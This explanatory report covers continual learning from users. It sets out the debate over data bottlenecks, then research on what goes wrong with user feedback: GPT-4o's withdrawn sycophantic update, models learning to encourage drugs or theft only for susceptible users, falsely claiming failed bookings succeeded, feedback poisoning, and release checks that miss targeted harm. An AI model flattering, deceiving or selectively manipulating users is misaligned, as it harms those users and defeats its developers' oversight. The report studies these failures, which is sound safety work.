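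A workplace is also much harder to simulate than an Atari game. If the model has never seen how a supplier reacts to a late payment, its simulation has to contain a guess, and repeated practice would only make the model better at dealing with that guess. Today's simulated customers differ from real ones in ways that can mislead training. Patel himself calls the idea speculative.

Even if dreaming worked, most of the practice would happen in a data centre. Live use would supply a small amount of information that the developer couldn't get elsewhere.

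### How fast could a model learn the rest of the economy?

Some researchers expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI automates AI research and each generation of models quickly builds a better one. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that this would not produce broad ability inside a data centre. If it did, slow practice in the outside world would hardly matter. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed expects an isolated AI to keep getting better at tests without becoming much better at the work they are meant to represent.

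Reed argues that models get good at what they practise, and that for most work they have nothing to practise on. Code is an exception, because the text of a program is the work itself. For running a company or negotiating a ceasefire, the internet mostly has descriptions and advice. He compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Even a model that needs a thousand times less data can't learn a task for which no useful data exists.

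Reed doesn't think simulation can fill the gap:

- An AI in a data centre couldn't tell whether it was really improving. Even in coding, he notes, the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a standard test.
- Some information doesn't exist until people act. A company finds out whether customers want a product by offering it to them, and no simulator can know their choices in advance.

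The automated researchers could instead try to invent a learner that masters each job as soon as it starts, but Reed doubts that they could recognise one without a wide range of real problems to test it on.

The research organisation Forethought takes the opposite view in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). It accepts that current models need too much data to learn every job, but expects automated research to produce a learner that needs no more data than a person. Training methods often transfer well between tasks, even though the trained models transfer badly. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the same algorithm, AlphaZero, mastered both games. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, also moved from text to images, sound and robot control.

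Collecting the data for such a learner would take months. Forethought suggests that 1,000 people in each occupation could wear cameras and record their screens, which would produce about 300 years of experience per occupation in four months. It expects AI to be able to automate most work in competitive industries within about a year of the explosion in AI research.

Companies might refuse to share their data. Forethought gives the example of three firms that supply bread, butter and cheese and earn $1 each. If all three sold their data to an AI company, total profits would rise to $9. If only two sold, the total would be $5, but the third firm could demand $4 of that $5 because nobody else had its knowledge. An equal split of the $9 would give each firm only $3, so each would have a reason to hold out. Forethought expects many companies to agree to exclusive deals instead, in which an AI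 trained on a company's data works only for that company. These deals would protect companies' secrets but slow learning, because the AI couldn't pool data from several firms.

Forethought also expects a shortage of data to slow the research itself. Today's models learned about the transformer from millions of articles and programs that people wrote. There would be no such material on a technique that AI invented last week, so an inefficient learner would struggle to master it. Forethought would be surprised if such problems more than doubled the length of the explosion. In a comment on Forethought's essay, a reader suggests that these problems might prevent the explosion, because good judgement about a fast-moving field may require human-like sample efficiency from the start.

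Reed and Forethought agree that a model needs real-world data to learn real jobs. They disagree about whether researchers can develop and test a general learner on digital tasks alone. If digital tasks are enough, the resulting model can learn a new job as fast as a person can. If not, improving the learner itself requires slow practice across the economy.

Forethought's examples don't settle this. AlphaZero shows that a method can transfer between tasks that a computer can simulate perfectly, such as chess and Go. The transformer transferred to images, but it needed large numbers of them to learn from. The human brain is a better example, since it evolved long before anyone read books or studied physics and can learn to do both. But it evolved in contact with the real world, which Reed thinks an isolated AI would lack.

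Recordings may also be less useful than Forethought suggests. They would create some of the data that Reed says doesn't exist, but they show only what people did, not what would have happened if they had acted differently. Four months of recordings also can't show how a two-year project turned out.

Forethought proposes a partial test in which researchers develop a learning method on maths and coding, then see how quickly it learns something very different, such as specialised accounting software or an online game. Success would weaken Reed's argument, but it would not show whether the method also works for tasks that involve people and markets. Even Forethought expects slower progress on skills specific to a single role, where the AI would have to shadow the one person who does the job, as a human apprentice would.

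## What can go wrong when a model learns from its users?

In April 2025, OpenAI began withdrawing a ChatGPT update four days after starting to release it, because the new model flattered people and agreed with them too readily. Training on users' ratings had probably made this worse. Experiments have produced more serious failures. In one, a model learned to give harmful encouragement only to the users who would reward it.

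### How users differ from hired labellers

Unlike hired labellers, who follow written guidelines and judge whatever the developer assigns, users follow no guidelines, choose when to respond, and often reward what pleases them at the time. They also reveal a lot about themselves as they chat, so a model can learn which answers a particular person will like, whereas it usually has no information about the labeller who will judge its answers.

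In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a Meta chat model partly on the heart emojis that people had added to its responses. They fitted a reward model to a million responses, a tenth of which had received a heart, and combined its score with separate scores for helpfulness and safety. They then tested three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on real users, with at least a million prompts for each.

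| Weight given to hearts in training | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often send a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version trained with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly when a user's message was unclear, despite a KL penalty in training. The reward model also penalised some proper refusals, because people seldom send a heart when a request is declined. It was poor at telling true answers from false ones.

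Only about 0.1% of messages received a heart, so the 28% increase is about 280 extra hearts per million prompts. When feedback is this rare, a small group can supply most of it. Suppose a tenth of users send hearts for 0.55% of the messages they receive and everyone else for 0.05%. The overall rate is then 0.1%, and that tenth supplies 55% of the hearts. In Meta's data, hearts were most common in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, so a model trained on them learns mainly from those conversations.

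### When users thank a model for failing

Users are often polite about bad work. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested how this affects a small Qwen3 model that shops for simulated customers by day and trains each night on the attempts a judge accepts. When the judge knew the true outcome of each purchase, the model's score rose from 13 out of 100 to 62 within a week and stayed there.

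Kongsilp then used a separate model to judge each attempt from the customer's reaction alone. Two of five runs reached 55 and 57 after two weeks. The other three fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night, because the judge had wrongly classified one to three messages like "thank you so much for trying" as praise, which taught the shopping model to stop buying anything.

An improved judge first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict. With this judge, four of five runs scored 53–60 after two weeks but fell to 9–22 by day 60, even though their few lessons were nearly all correct. Letting the model judge its own work was no better in the long run. When the model had the customer's comments to help it, its score peaked at about 52 in the first week and ended the year at 5.

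Reactions were least useful when customers couldn't see the result. In a customer-service test where only the agent could see the database, the improved judge read the reactions correctly, yet 80% of the lessons it selected came from failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. The models were small and the customers simulated, but real people also missed such failures in the τ-bench study by Zhou and colleagues.

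### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update to GPT-4o combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The ratings probably added to the problem because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

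A reward that slightly favours agreement can have a large effect on a model's behaviour. With a KL penalty weight of 0.1, raising an agreeable answer's score by 0.2 multiplies its odds under the optimal policy by about 7. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) develops this argument and tests it on several models. The reward's bias towards agreement predicted the direction in which their behaviour changed.

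OpenAI's tests missed the model's sycophancy. The model did well on the standard tests, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, though their concerns were mostly about tone and style. OpenAI released the model because of the users' response, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

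The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the subject, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B results are good. It also promised to give expert testers' impressions more weight and planned an early, opt-in test phase for some updates. It called its explanation of the causes an early assessment and gave no figures for how much the ratings contributed.

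A model can become sycophantic without user ratings. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy after each stage of training in Olmo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3. When the models had only learned to imitate example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. On one benchmark, Olmo 3's score rose most during a later stage of training with verifiable rewards, from 82% to 94%. But Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 learned from preference pairs that other models wrote, so the study can't show what ratings from live users would do.

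### Learning which users to manipulate

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tested what a model learns when some users reward harmful answers. The experiment used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and 128,000 opening prompts. In each round, Llama talked to simulated users, and another language model rated its answers as those users would. Llama was then trained on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, and the new version started the next round.

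| Setting | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-style chat wants to take drugs, steal or hurt someone | Encourage the user, sometimes with practical advice |
| A booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error | Claim that the booking had succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| A user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users tried it |
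| A user asks a political question | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds. At first every simulated user rewarded them, which is unrealistic, so the researchers repeated the therapy-style chats with only 2% of users rewarding them. The model learned to recognise those users from their background and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

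Training favours a model that gives each group of users the answers they rate highly, because this raises its average score. Suppose 2% of users score encouragement +1 and honest advice −1, and all other users do the opposite. A model that gives everyone honest advice earns an average of 0.96, but one that gives each group what it prefers earns 1. To a developer watching average ratings, the change would look like a small improvement.

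Standard tests didn't reveal the harm. With 2% of users susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original on benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples to the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data, but it improved the benchmark scores. Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking test the model stopped lying and became better at talking people out of trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

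Larger models, including one with 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour. But the users were simulated, and the researchers concede that some of their feedback was unrealistic. The argument, though, requires only that a small group of real people reward harmful answers. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on a leading model of 2026. Meta's test with real users had milder results, mostly a more cheerful tone and too many goodbyes.

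### An assessment describes one version

A safety assessment describes the checkpoint that the assessors tested. If a thorough assessment takes two weeks and a developer releases a new checkpoint every five hours, as Cursor can, users will be using the 67th checkpoint after the one tested by the time the results arrive.

Each new version of a model may differ very little from the one before. Suppose a model wrongly complies with 1% of harmful requests, and each update adds 0.05 percentage points. By the usual statistical standard, detecting the change between two consecutive versions would take about 640,000 test requests for each. After 67 updates the rate would be about 4.4%, and 360 requests per version would be enough to distinguish the latest version from the original. Developers should therefore compare each new version with a fixed reference as well as with the previous version. *A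 Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) similarly warns that an agent can drift over hundreds or thousands of interactions with nothing unusual at any single step.

Keeping the weights fixed doesn't fully solve the problem, because saved memories can also change how a model behaves after it has passed an assessment (*Context Scaling*, 2026).

### What each check can miss

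Developers have several ways to catch a bad update:

| Check | What it can do | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before each release | Detect failures that someone has written a test for | New kinds of failure, and harm to a few kinds of user |
| Gradual rollout | Expose faults that users notice and dislike | Behaviour that users enjoy, and harm that appears later |
| A limit on drift | Prevent large overall changes | Large changes in a small share of conversations |
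| Rollback | Restore an earlier version once someone finds a fault | Harm already done, and lessons already passed to other models |
| Periodic full assessment | Find slow drift and subtle problems | Anything that changes before the next assessment |

How sycophantic a model appears depends heavily on the test. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes two benchmarks that ranked the same models in opposite orders, with Gemini the most sycophantic on one and the least on the other. Researchers also usually test models through the API, and the same model can behave differently in the public app.

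One simple measure of drift, from *RADE* (2026), is the share of test requests whose type of outcome changes in the new version, such as from an answer to a refusal. If 12 of 1,000 outcomes change, the drift is 1.2%, and someone can inspect those 12. But this measure would miss a false claim that a booking succeeded, because true and false claims both count as answers.

A limit on average KL divergence can miss targeted harm too. Suppose the model gives 2% of users responses that the original model was 150 times less likely to write, and doesn't change for anyone else. The average divergence is only 0.02 × ln 150, or about 0.1. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) instead limits how far a measure of safety may fall, but calculating that measure requires testing many slightly altered copies of the model, which takes a lot of compute.

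Rolling back a faulty model is harder when updates are frequent. OpenAI took about two days after the full release to recognise the fault in GPT-4o. In that time, a developer updating every five hours could have produced about ten more versions, each trained on people's reactions to a flawed model. The developer would have to discard them all. It would also have to trace any other models trained on their output, because *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) cites evidence that a model can pass on a trait through text that doesn't openly express it.

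*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends recording which data went into each version, reviewing how versions differ, and running safety tests on a limited release. For systems that learn to predict their surroundings, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) suggests trying out an update before giving it full control, and freezing learning if warning signs grow.

### Deliberately false feedback

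Some users try to teach a model bad behaviour, which researchers call feedback poisoning. This takes less effort when feedback is rare. At Meta's rate, a million messages receive about 1,000 hearts, so 100 accounts could double the total by sending ten hearts each. If they all rewarded the same kind of answer, they could strongly influence the reward model.

Better sample efficiency would make poisoning even easier. A model that can learn a useful skill from 20 interactions might also learn a harmful one from 20 malicious interactions. In Kongsilp's shopping test, one to three wrong lessons were enough to ruin a run, even though nobody had planted them. Williams and colleagues add that users could, deliberately or by accident, train a model to misbehave only with people with a particular profile. Ordinary tests would be unlikely to find such behaviour.

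A developer can limit how much any one account influences training and ask an independent judge to check the feedback. But account limits don't stop someone who controls thousands of accounts, and a strict filter may throw out honest complaints from people with unusual needs. Han and colleagues tried removing examples in which users had reacted badly to proper refusals, but this helped only slightly. They ultimately kept these examples in the data and relied on the separate safety score.

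### Consent and deletion

Labellers know that they are producing training data, but users may not be thinking about this when they paste in a contract or describe a friend's illness, and the friend hasn't agreed to the information being used. European Union data-protection law covers such material, and continues to apply alongside the AI Act under Article 2(7) of the Act, as reproduced by ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws.

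*Context Scaling* recommends that developers record people's consent, track where data came from and build systems that can forget. Forgetting is difficult once a conversation has influenced the weights, because deleting the stored text doesn't remove what the model learned from it. The surest remedy is to return to an earlier checkpoint and retrain without the conversation. If a user withdrew consent after 30 days of updates every five hours, this would mean going back 144 versions.

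Training on the user's own device avoids sending conversations to the developer. Kongsilp's entire system ran on one graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. But with on-device training, the developer can't easily see what the model is learning, so the user might be the only one to notice a collapse like those in the shopping test.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act has specific rules for high-risk systems that keep learning after release. Most coding assistants and general chatbots are not high-risk, so they fall outside these rules. The Digital Omnibus, a law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these rules. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices and toys.

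Providers must have a high-risk system assessed again after a "substantial modification". Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, what a system learns after release doesn't count as one if the provider set out and documented the changes at the first assessment. A provider could probably specify a retraining schedule and a permitted range of accuracy, but it couldn't list everything that users will teach the system. The Omnibus also amended Article 43, but the Commission's online text doesn't yet include the amendments, so the wording of this exception may have changed.

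The European Commission's *Article 15* requires providers to reduce feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. Suppose a recruitment system recommends mostly graduates of a few universities, and managers interview only the people it recommends. The system then gets feedback only on the people it recommended, and none on whether those it rejected would have done well. Article 15 also requires protection against data poisoning.

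High-risk systems already on the market when the AI Act's rules take effect are covered only if their design later changes significantly, so providers will need to know whether continued learning counts as such a change. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) points out that a new use can also bring a system under the rules. For example, a company might start using a general assistant to rank job applicants.

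Other parts of the Act already apply. Legal 500 lists a ban on manipulative or deceptive techniques, in force since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It is less clear how the ban would apply to manipulation that a model learned from user ratings without anyone intending it. Providers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026.

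### What real users reveal, and what slow review protects

The strongest argument for learning from users is that they expose failures that simulated customers and hired labellers can miss. At Cursor, programmers' reactions helped reveal flaws in the reward. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI concluded that tests will never catch everything and that real use helps it find subtle problems such as changes in tone.

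Learning from users works best when they can see the model's failures. A programmer soon notices that code doesn't run, but may not notice a security hole. Developers can also use feedback to monitor a model without training the model on it. Meta used a reward model to predict how often users would send hearts to ten new versions of its model. The predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rates, although none of those versions had been trained to earn hearts.

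Faster learning could also remove a benefit of slow human review. People who label responses or try out a model for days before its release may notice problems that nobody thought to measure. The expert testers of GPT-4o sensed that something was wrong even though the tests and the users' ratings looked good. On a five-hour cycle, they would have had less than one working day with each version.

A developer could let the model learn continuously but release a new version only once a week, after experts had spent time with it. That would replace about 34 releases a week with one. But the model would then be training on reactions to a version up to a week old, which gives up much of the benefit of fresh data.
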